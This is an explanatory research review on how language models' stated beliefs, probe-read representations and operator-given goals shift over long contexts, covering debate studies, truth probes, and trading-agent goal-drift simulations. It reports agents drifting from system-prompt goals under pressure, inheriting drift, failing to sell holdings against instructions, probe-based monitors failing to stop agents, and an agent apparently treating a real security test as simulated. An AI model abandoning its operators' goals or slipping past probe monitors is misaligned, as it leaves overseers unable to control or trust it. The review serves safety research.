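METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. It has access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period in question, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. It appears not to have published its findings yet. Two other METR publications from the same autumn could be mistaken for these findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR's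 report of 5 November is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

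## Judgements and internal concepts that shift within one conversation

As Mythos 5's run went on, acknowledgements that its plan might affect real systems almost disappeared from its output. Few agents will encounter a misconfigured security test, but many work through long conversations and documents. Researchers can look for the same kind of change in those settings by asking a model for a judgement before and after its context fills up.

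### Answers before and after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested six models from 2025. They first recorded a model's answer to a question. The model then debated the topic with another model, faced one trying to persuade it, read long texts, or did research online. Finally, they repeated the original question with all of that material still in the context and the model's weights unchanged.

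They measured each model's position in two ways. To measure its stated belief, they asked the model to choose between a statement that supported a position and one that opposed it. To measure its behaviour, they gave it a task and a set of tools, and its choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model might say that it supports veganism or pick a vegan restaurant. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action expressed.

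The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety requests chosen because one model in the pair would carry them out and the other would refuse. For reading and research, Geng and colleagues used 51 political survey questions on topics such as gun control, and up to 80,000 words from publications by conservative and progressive figures. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position changed, with stated belief first and tool choice second.

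| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

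GPT-5 changed its stated belief after a debate more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models changed their tool choices about equally often. A tester who only asked for their opinions would therefore wrongly expect Claude's tool use to be much steadier. When one model spent ten rounds persuading another, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

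The safety requests come closest to testing a goal such as "avoid harm". If a model refuses a request before the debate and accepts it afterwards, it no longer treats that request as harmful, at least in what it says. However, models already disagreed on these requests, and judgements on borderline cases are presumably the easiest to change. A change of mind is also not always a fault, since a model should sometimes accept a good argument.

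The effects of reading were smaller, but the evidence is in one respect more convincing. Geng and colleagues found that reading moved stated beliefs towards the political leaning of the text, which random variation between two answers would not do. Doing research had less effect than reading, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task put whole documents into the context.

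It is harder to say whether the picture or the criterion moved. The persuasion trials offer a hint, because Geng and colleagues told the persuading model which technique to use. If only the picture had moved, new facts should have worked and appeals to values should not. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on information, and in 60.8% when it relied on values. Facts did somewhat better, but values did nearly as well. (A persuader told to appeal to values can still slip in some facts, so the comparison isn't clean.)

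Geng and colleagues also tried removing the relevant information from the texts. On a smaller set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90% of cases, both with the full texts and with the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question masked. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its stated belief in 90% of cases when it read only those 200 sentences, which suggests that either the information or the framing was enough. With three texts and ten questions, each figure is based on about 30 judgements, so small differences mean little.

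### How a probe for factuality works

A model's answers don't show whether its representation of the topic has changed. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes a concept, and researchers read it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and tracked the probes' readings as a conversation went on.

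They began with generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They balanced the set so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, since otherwise a probe could score well just by detecting the word "yes". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already written as its answer and once with "No", and recorded its internal activity as it processed that word. Supplying the answers let them observe how the model represents a false answer even if it would never give one itself.

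The activity at one layer of the model is a long list of numbers, which we can call h. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which finds a set of weights w and a constant k so that the score

φ = w · h + k

is high for true answers and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score measures how far a given answer lies along it. They trained the probe on 90% of the questions and checked it on the other 10%.

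To summarise a whole set of questions, they used a margin. If q is a question, a⁺ its true answer and a⁻ its false answer, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose the true answer to one question scores 3 and the false answer scores −2. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the true answer later scores −1 and the false answer 2, it adds −3. A negative margin therefore means that, on balance, the probe rates false answers as more factual than true ones. This is worse than a margin near zero, which would only mean that the probe had stopped telling them apart.

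### Opposite day and the ethics probe

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a very simple conversation. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, the model agrees, and they exchange two examples. Within these three turns, the factuality margin became negative on science questions that the probe had not been trained on. They trained a second probe on yes/no questions about ethics, and its margin reversed too. Both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

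The readings on opposite day suggest that the probe had been tracking the answer the model was expected to give, not that the model changed its view of physics or morality. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so the expected answer is ordinarily the true one. A probe can't distinguish the two if they always coincide in its training data, but on opposite day they differ.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained a more robust probe for factuality, using examples from both opposite day and an empty context, to find a direction that separates true from false answers regardless of which the user has asked for. All their later conversations use this probe and concern factuality. They observed the ethics reversal only on opposite day, so it is not evidence that a more robust ethics probe would reverse in an ordinary conversation.

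### Facts that held and facts that reversed

The robust factuality probe still reversed during longer conversations, but only on the topic under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two prewritten conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic. The reversal appeared at almost every layer where the probe worked, so reading a different layer would not have avoided it.

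Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct, which is a separate measure from the probe's readings.

| Questions about | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
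| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

A model that guessed would get about half of the questions right, so Gemma's 0% on chakras reflects a consistent reversal. The fall on identity questions is also relevant to an agent's picture of its situation, because those questions include whether it is a large language model. The consciousness result is more open to argument, since people dispute the right answers. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

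Replaying somebody else's words might seem an artificial way to change a model, so they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and the margin reversed again.

Openly fictional material had a much weaker effect. The readings hardly moved when the context contained a science-fiction story, requested by the user, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

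Representations changed more in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of size from the smaller model's weaker ability to use long contexts. Either way, representations seem to change most in the models that follow a conversation best.

The changes also affected steering, in which researchers alter a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activity just before the model answers that predicts whether "yes" is the right answer. Adding it in an empty context pushed Gemma towards "yes" on every question. After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "no" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its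 normal effect. Testing the intervention on one long conversation would therefore not have revealed that its effect would reverse in another.

### Words that take on new meanings

In Lampinen's conversations, words such as "chakra" keep their dictionary meaning, but the status of claims about them changes. A context can also teach a model a new use for a familiar word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) showed this by placing unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a square grid. They generated a walk that moved from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list but not the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to work out which words were neighbours.

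As the list grew, the model's representations of the words rearranged themselves to match the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore low when neighbours have similar representations. It fell as the context grew, and the model's predictions began to improve rapidly shortly after the energy reached its minimum. Remembering which pairs had already appeared could not explain how accuracy rose.

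When Park and colleagues arranged the words in a ring, the model's representations shifted across layers from the words' usual meanings towards their positions in the ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits. In a later layer they were almost opposite each other, as they were in the ring.

Some meanings were harder to shift. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in their usual order. When Park and colleagues put the days in a shuffled order, the usual circle remained the dominant pattern and the new order appeared only as a weaker one. The model still learned to follow the new order, given enough context. Words such as "user" and "harm" also have strong associations from training. If they behave like weekdays, a model might act on a new use of them while its representations still look mostly normal.

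However, a model may not be able to apply what it has learned in this way. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the rearrangement in four open models and then asked them to use it. The models could continue the list when it was part of their own reply. They often failed when it was in the user's message, although the grid was just as clear in their representations.

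In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and had to apply it to a new word. They did poorly, with about 40% correct on the smaller grid. They did much better when Lepori and colleagues told them each word's position, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Leading commercial reasoning models, which write out their thinking, were more successful but still unreliable. So a model can contain a rearranged representation that doesn't affect its behaviour on a new task, and finding one inside an agent would not show that the agent's goals now refer to something else.

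### How evidence in the context adds up

Park's model changed suddenly after a long period in which little seemed to happen. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers a formula that predicts this pattern. The paper treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses: that its input text calls for some concept c, such as a narcissistic character, and that it doesn't.

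By Bayes' rule, the odds on c after reading the context equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better c explains the context. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each example contributes its own amount of evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Models get less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues replace N with a power of N that grows more slowly:

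log odds on c = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b represents the odds before any examples, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly further examples lose value. In the last term, which represents steering, m is the strength of the intervention and a is its effect. If L is the log odds, the probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Some invented numbers show why the change looks sudden. If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, with no steering, the log odds after N examples are √N − 6. After 4 examples the log odds are −4, a probability of about 2%. The probability is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A tester who stopped at 4 examples would see almost no sign of the character that dominates at 64.

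The crossing point comes from setting the log odds to zero:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, the amount of context needed to change the model's behaviour is 6² = 36. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, that amount falls to 4² = 16. A fairly small intervention inside the model can therefore more than halve the context needed.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues filled a model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which it had answered as a particular character would, for example a psychopathic one. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. The crossing points the formula predicted correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

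The formula fits the results impressively well, but the tests covered a narrow kind of situation. Every example pointed to the same character, there were only two hypotheses, and the formula describes average behaviour. The three models in the main tests were small, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. A working agent gets mixed evidence from many sources, so nobody could simply use the formula to work out how many messages it would take for the agent to mistake a supplier for its user.

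In these experiments, "belief" means the weight that a model gives to one character over another when it decides how to answer. A model could become almost certain that the text calls for a narcissist without changing any of its beliefs about the world. The formula therefore describes how a model takes on a role at least as much as it describes how the model's factual beliefs change.

### Evidence that the model is playing a role

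Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as an explanation for the reversals they found. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. They replayed the argument to Gemma and used a probe to measure factuality after each message. After the first few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. It is more plausible that the probe was picking up what the current speaker would say than that Gemma's settled beliefs changed with every message.

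The weak effect of the stories supports the same conclusion, because they contained similar ideas without giving Gemma a role to play. But it is weaker evidence, since a reader who was forming real beliefs would also trust a novel less than a conversation. The similarity between replayed conversations and Gemma's own is even weaker evidence, because both explanations predict it if the model treats the earlier replies as its own.

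Another trial resembles the correction test. At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to review the conversation for problems. In the scripted reply, the model criticised its earlier claims. The readings on chakras moved a good way back towards normal, though the margin did not fully recover. The user had supplied no facts about chakras, so the model's new role as critic may explain much of this recovery. However, the criticism itself could have cued the facts, and the mention of an evaluation could have made the model's answers more cautious. The margin on generic questions also fell somewhat, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

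Other research supports the idea of role-play but complicates the link with internal readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They applied a truth probe to false claims the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and to similar false claims the character would have rejected. When its instructions described the character in detail, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. Yet the probe scored the claims the character would have believed only slightly higher than the others, and these scores stayed below the range of true statements. Filling the context with biographical facts had a similarly small effect.

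In Lampinen's experiments a role reversed the probe's readings, while in Sturgeon's it barely moved them. The difference may come from the conversations. Lampinen's models spent several turns committing themselves to claims about one topic, while Sturgeon's were given a character whose errors concerned well-established science. The text each probe read seems less likely to explain it. Lampinen's probe read the model's own answer and Sturgeon's read a claim in the user's message, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they put the claim in the model's reply. Running both designs on one model would help settle this.

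Some kinds of training move the truth probe much further. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on harmful data that causes misbehavior well beyond the topic of the training, false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the probe's "false" range to its "true" range. Training on a historical character's answers moved the character's false beliefs only 5% of the way. The model trained on harmful data defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the model trained on the character's answers. Adopting a role in conversation thus seems to be shallower than a change in what the model treats as true, at least for settled facts. But if the model has tools, actions it takes in a role still have real effects.

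### What this means for checking goals from the inside

A tester who doesn't trust an agent's words might train a probe before release to detect harm or falsehood, and stop the agent whenever the probe detects either. Lampinen's results show how such a probe could pass every test in short contexts but later rate a false claim as factual, so the agent would not be stopped.

A tester could check the probe during the conversation with questions whose answers are known. Questions about general facts would give false reassurance, because the probe's readings on those held steady while its readings on the topic reversed. The questions would have to concern the topic under discussion, and the tester would need to know the answers independently. For most facts about who an agent is dealing with, the tester would therefore have to know more than the agent does.

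The newest evidence on morality comes from models told to play political characters. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) first trained probes for truth and morality without assigning the models a character, using uncontroversial examples such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. They then told the models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and gave them controversial statements and actions. The probe readings became politically slanted, and a model's assigned politics affected whether the same action registered as moral.

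Kozlowski and colleagues also found that the relations between concepts had changed. With no instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's representations showed almost no correlation between how liberal and how good a word was (0.02). When playing a liberal, the model linked "liberal" with "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and when playing a conservative, it linked "conservative" with "good" about as strongly (0.79). This goes further than the opposite-day result, because no one had told the model to reverse its answers. The morality probe may still have read the character's moral views correctly. Either way, it would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the agent itself still counted an act as harmful.

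The same difficulty affects any attempt to check whom a goal refers to. Suppose testers train a probe to recognise requests from the user, and in every training example the office assistant carries out Ruth's requests and ignores everybody else's. The probe could learn to recognise the user, or just requests that the assistant is about to carry out. Months later, the probe responds to a request from the supplier. Its reading is the same whether the assistant has mistaken him for Ruth, widened its criterion for "the user", or decided to help him for some other reason while correctly identifying him as the supplier.

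Training on examples that separate the alternatives should help, as the opposite-day examples did for factuality, but it only removes the confusions that somebody has thought of. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, try a more general approach. They have a model answer questions as deceptive and honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and find the few directions along which its internal activity varies most between characters. Probes that use only these directions worked better on most new datasets than probes trained on all of the activity, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Mahadik and Skapars tested two small Llama models on deception and flattery, and did not test whether the probes keep working over a long conversation.

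Internal readings are more useful alongside behaviour. For Sturgeon's historical characters, a claim's probe score helped to predict whether the model would stand by the claim when challenged. The model stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. This relationship is too loose to settle an individual case, which is also a reason for caution about the hints in Anthropic's internal readings that Mythos 5 represented its environment as real while calling it simulated. Those readings came from a very long context full of talk about simulations, where Lampinen's results suggest that concepts such as "real" are most likely to have shifted.

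## Trading agents that take up a goal from their context

The models in the previous section were answering questions and had not been given a goal to keep. A working agent usually has one in its system prompt, the instructions an operator places at the start of the context. The system prompt stays there for the whole run, so the agent could in principle consult it before every action. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents still move away from such a goal when the rest of the context points to a different one.

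### The simulation and its scores

The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment fund, Apex Capital. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each time step is one quarter. The agent receives a budget, news and a list of stocks, and it can look up companies' emissions and buy or sell stocks. It can't serve both goals at once. In one sample quarter, for example, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% for the heavy emitters and less than 2% for the others.

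In the pressure trials, the agent also reads about rival funds doing better and gets emails from unhappy investors and staff, along with distracting technical questions. Once it starts buying the wrong stocks, it sees articles praising the fund's new direction. None of these messages contains an order to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues first ran each agent without pressure and recorded φ_b, the share of its available money that it put into stocks matching its goal. They then measured the same share under pressure, φ_e, and took the difference:

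drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e

If an agent invests 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of the study, explains that only movement away from the goal is a potential safety concern. A second score, drift through inaction, applies to agents that begin the scored period with the wrong stocks. It compares those stocks' share of the final portfolio with their share in the baseline run.

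The pressure trials lasted 30 quarters. In a harder set-up, called goal switching, the researchers prompted the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a means to its own goal. For example, it had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion, then switch at once to minimising emissions and sell its heavy emitters. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and they scored the ten quarters after it. They ran every condition 20 times.

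### What the first four models did

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most with the profit goal, both scoring above 0.9. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

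The messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, for example when a pension fund complained that its retirees were paying for the environmental mandate. So some of the drift probably came from a conflict between the goal in the prompt and values from training, rather than from losing track of the goal.

Goal switching caused more drift, even with the more emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Without added pressure, Haiku almost never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell. Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, some of which began with a first phase of about 86,000 tokens.

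### How a means can pass for the main goal

Profit in the first phase is an instrumental goal, pursued for the sake of another. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in general as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. Its example is an agent that checks other agents' work and rejects results that already satisfy the task, because it gives too much weight to its own job of keeping out doubtful results. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of a lasting version, *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts a means as an end.

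An agent can learn its purpose from its prompt or infer it from its past actions. After 64 quarters, the record of profit-seeking runs to tens of thousands of words, while the prompt is a few paragraphs long. If the agent relies on the record, it will conclude that its purpose is to make money.

That inference is a mistake. Under the two-phase instruction, an agent whose final goal is low emissions buys heavy emitters throughout the first phase, just as an agent that only wanted profit would. The purchases are equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule they leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Only an agent that overlooks why it made them would be misled. In the second phase, buying a heavy emitter does favour the profit hypothesis if the agent assumes that it has been acting correctly, so one mistaken purchase can seem to justify another.

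Further trials by Arike and colleagues help to show how the record affected drift. When the researchers emptied the context after the first phase but kept the prompt and the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase, so the complicated portfolio alone did not explain the agents' difficulty. Drift was also much lower when they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, except in Haiku's failure to sell. This suggests that distance from the prompt was not the main cause either.

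In the last trial, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, but they call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They attribute the rise to pattern-matching, in which a model continues the kind of response it sees in its context. Random strings contain no rival goal, and an agent that keeps producing nonsense gets the maximum drift score because it can't buy anything, even though it has adopted no new purpose. The trial is therefore better evidence of copying than of a mistaken inference about purpose.

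The agents' own accounts are more informative. At the end of one run, Haiku correctly described both phases. It then said that the strategy had moved from a strict environmental focus to abandoning environmental constraints entirely, and that it now chose stocks purely for growth and returns, although no one at the fund had decided this. In another run, GPT-4o was asked to state its goal. While answering, it noticed the heavy emitters it had failed to sell and recommended selling them. The question gave it no new facts, so the most likely explanation is that the goal had lapsed and the question brought it back.

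### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation again with GPT-4o-mini and newer models. They used a different score, based on where the agent's money is at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Here S is the money in stocks that match the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total. With 80% in matching stocks and 20% in conflicting ones, the score is again 0.2. Arike's score covers all purchases in the scored period, so early mistakes continue to count, whereas this score returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

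Under 30 quarters of direct pressure, with profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then took the full record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards environmental stocks and had each of the other models continue from it for ten quarters, repeating this ten times per model. The system prompt still contained the instruction to maximise profits.

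The table shows how each model did after this takeover and in two further tests. In one, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run. In the other, a user message contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | After taking over the drifted record | When the system prompt's goal was reversed | When a user message contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently kept to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
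| GPT-5-mini | Consistently kept to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched | Followed the system prompt more often than the standard version |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Typically some drift | Consistently failed to switch | Usually followed the user |
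| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopted the drift | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Consistently failed to switch | Third best, after the two GPT-5 models |

Models had more difficulty recovering when they took over after goal switching. GPT-4o-mini completed a first phase of low-emission investing and ten more quarters, and another model then had ten quarters to recover. Only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently returned to zero when the first phase had lasted 16 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32.

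Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. For example, in a run where Qwen had built up its own portfolio, it identified two holdings that were lowering returns but kept them because it had no explicit instruction to sell. It did this even though its prompt had told it to put all its money, including existing investments, towards the current goal.

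These results don't give a general rate at which agents inherit drift, because every takeover under pressure started from the same GPT-4o-mini run and most models varied considerably between their ten continuations. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen showed notable drift after taking over a record made under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

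The models are also from 2025. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures a related effect, how much newer models' personas drift after long coding sessions. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The drift appeared early in a session and did not grow, so a longer record may not always mean more drift.

### Which tests predicted resistance

A model's tendency to rank its system prompt above later messages was a poor predictor of whether it resisted drift. The contradiction test measured this tendency by following the profit goal with a user message that told the agent to minimise emissions instead. Qwen did better on this test than every model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. This may be because a contrary order openly conflicts with the original goal, while a drifted record contains no order to refuse.

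The reversal test came closer to the problem because it set the prompt against the agent's own record. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and planned to sell everything. It was wrong about its past, since it had followed the goal it had at the time. But it followed the prompt over the record, which an agent also needs to do after inheriting someone else's mistakes.

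This test was not a reliable predictor either, because the standard version of Gemini switched goals when the prompt changed but still adopted inherited drift. Reasoning in writing before acting helped more consistently in takeovers, though often the model then identified the goal but did not fully act on it.

Clearer wording made the largest difference for GPT-5-mini, which kept fully to the goal only when the prompt said that the budget included money already invested. Under the vaguer prompt, its score rose partly because "budget" could be read as only the new money. The word was ambiguous from the start, so what it referred to may not have changed during the run.

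GPT-5-mini's resistance also did not carry over to programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and placed comments in the code that argued against it. When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5-mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. It drifted little when the rule favoured security. The direction of the pressure mattered as well as its strength. An agent that ignores appeals to the environment may still give way to a value that its training made stronger.

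### Commitment drift and binding drift

In the August 2026 preprint *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi argues that goal drift includes at least two kinds of failure. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, for instance because a memory summary omitted it. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both in the context, but the agent loses the connection between them.

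Suppose Ruth tells the office assistant to keep her newest client's file confidential. If the instruction drops out of the context and the assistant later shares the file, this is commitment drift. In binding drift, the instruction is still in the context, but the assistant applies it to a different client and shares the newest client's file.

Arjmandi proposes to counter binding drift with a program that shows the model every active goal next to the objects it concerns, in the same place in the context each turn. For commitment drift, Arjmandi proposes a program that stores the plan outside the model and gives the plan to the model when it is about to act.

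Arjmandi tested both on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Ordinary code keeps the agent's records, and the language model can only submit proposals to it. The code accepts a claim about the game only if a prediction that the agent logged beforehand comes true. Each repair can be switched off separately. To measure drift when the agent has no stored plan, the code computes the plan the full system would have made, hides it from the model, and compares each action with it. An action of the planned kind aimed at the wrong object counts as a binding error, and an action that matches neither the planned kind nor the planned target counts as abandonment.

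The abandonment score was 0 with the plan store on and 1, the maximum, with it off, though the latter score could be calculated in only two of three runs. Binding errors stayed at 0 whether or not the binding repair was on, and a second game gave the same result.

The jump from 0 to 1 is weak evidence that an agent loses a goal it once held, because it measures the agent against a plan that nobody had shown it. The result does show that a stored plan guides the agent when the agent can read it.

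The evidence on binding is weaker still, because the code checks which object each action hits and discards misdirected results. Binding errors therefore can't appear, as Arjmandi acknowledges. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) likewise describes the binding error as zero by construction. An early bug produced false signs of drift by crediting clicks to the wrong objects. The preprint is the work of one independent researcher, its main result comes from one game, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs. Arjmandi reports these limits and has published the code. The distinction is useful, but the experiment doesn't establish that binding drift occurs in practice.

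Serval's own experiment comes closer to showing a change in what a goal refers to. A small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a long list of records, writing down a running count of how many it had processed. About a hundred steps in, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier lines. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a program put the correct count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps.

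The instruction to count records had not changed, but the model took the current count from its own record. Giving it the true fact corrected this. The result resembles a passed correction test, but Serval repeated the correction at every step, so it isn't clear that one correction would have been enough.

Reminders can also do harm. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every step, the model made mistakes in recognising records it had already seen. This happened within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. A fix that keeps adding the goal to the context would need testing for similar side effects.

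### A dropped goal or a reference shift

Commitment drift means that the assistant drops a goal, whereas binding drift would be a change in what the goal refers to. If the assistant still protects "the newest client" but is wrong about which client that is, its beliefs about the clients have changed, but its criterion for whom to protect has not.

The trading agents fit neither description well. Arjmandi counts their failures as commitment drift, but their system prompt never left the context. They also kept the link between the goal and its objects, since they could look up each company's emissions and "minimise emissions" still picked out the same stocks. In most of these runs, the agent stopped buying according to the goal because another goal or a habit had replaced it. A clear case is a model that says the goal is profit but keeps its low-growth stocks.

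Haiku's account suggests that a reference shift can occur in a more general goal than the one in the agent's instructions. An agent told to minimise emissions also has a goal from its training, to do what its operator wants. If it comes to believe, falsely, that the fund has given up its environmental policy, it will take "what the operator wants" to refer to profit, even though the criterion is the same. The simulation may encourage this belief, because the articles that appear after an agent drifts praise the fund's "restructuring" as though it were company policy.

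Arike and colleagues anticipated the related objection that the messages might persuade an agent it had found a better way to reach its original goal. They avoided this by giving reasons unrelated to that goal, such as higher returns for pensioners. But the agent might still believe that the fund's policy had changed. To test this, the fund's managers could tell a drifting agent that the policy still stands. If the agent returned to low-emission stocks, that would suggest it had held a false belief, since the message would give no new information to an agent that already knew the policy and wasn't acting on it. However, the message would also remind the agent of its goal, which could itself explain the return.

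### Holding a bad goal more firmly

A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its system prompt, whatever the prompt asks for. The emergency-room prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their medical condition. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the pressure on the agent included reports of their deaths. An agent that began to put the sickest patients first would have scored as drifting. Most of the newer models kept to the prompt and put insured patients first.

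Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also be harder to correct, and that it could pursue a harmful aim for longer if it had one. They argue that agents' current inability to hold a goal over long contexts limits the risk of deception and manipulation.

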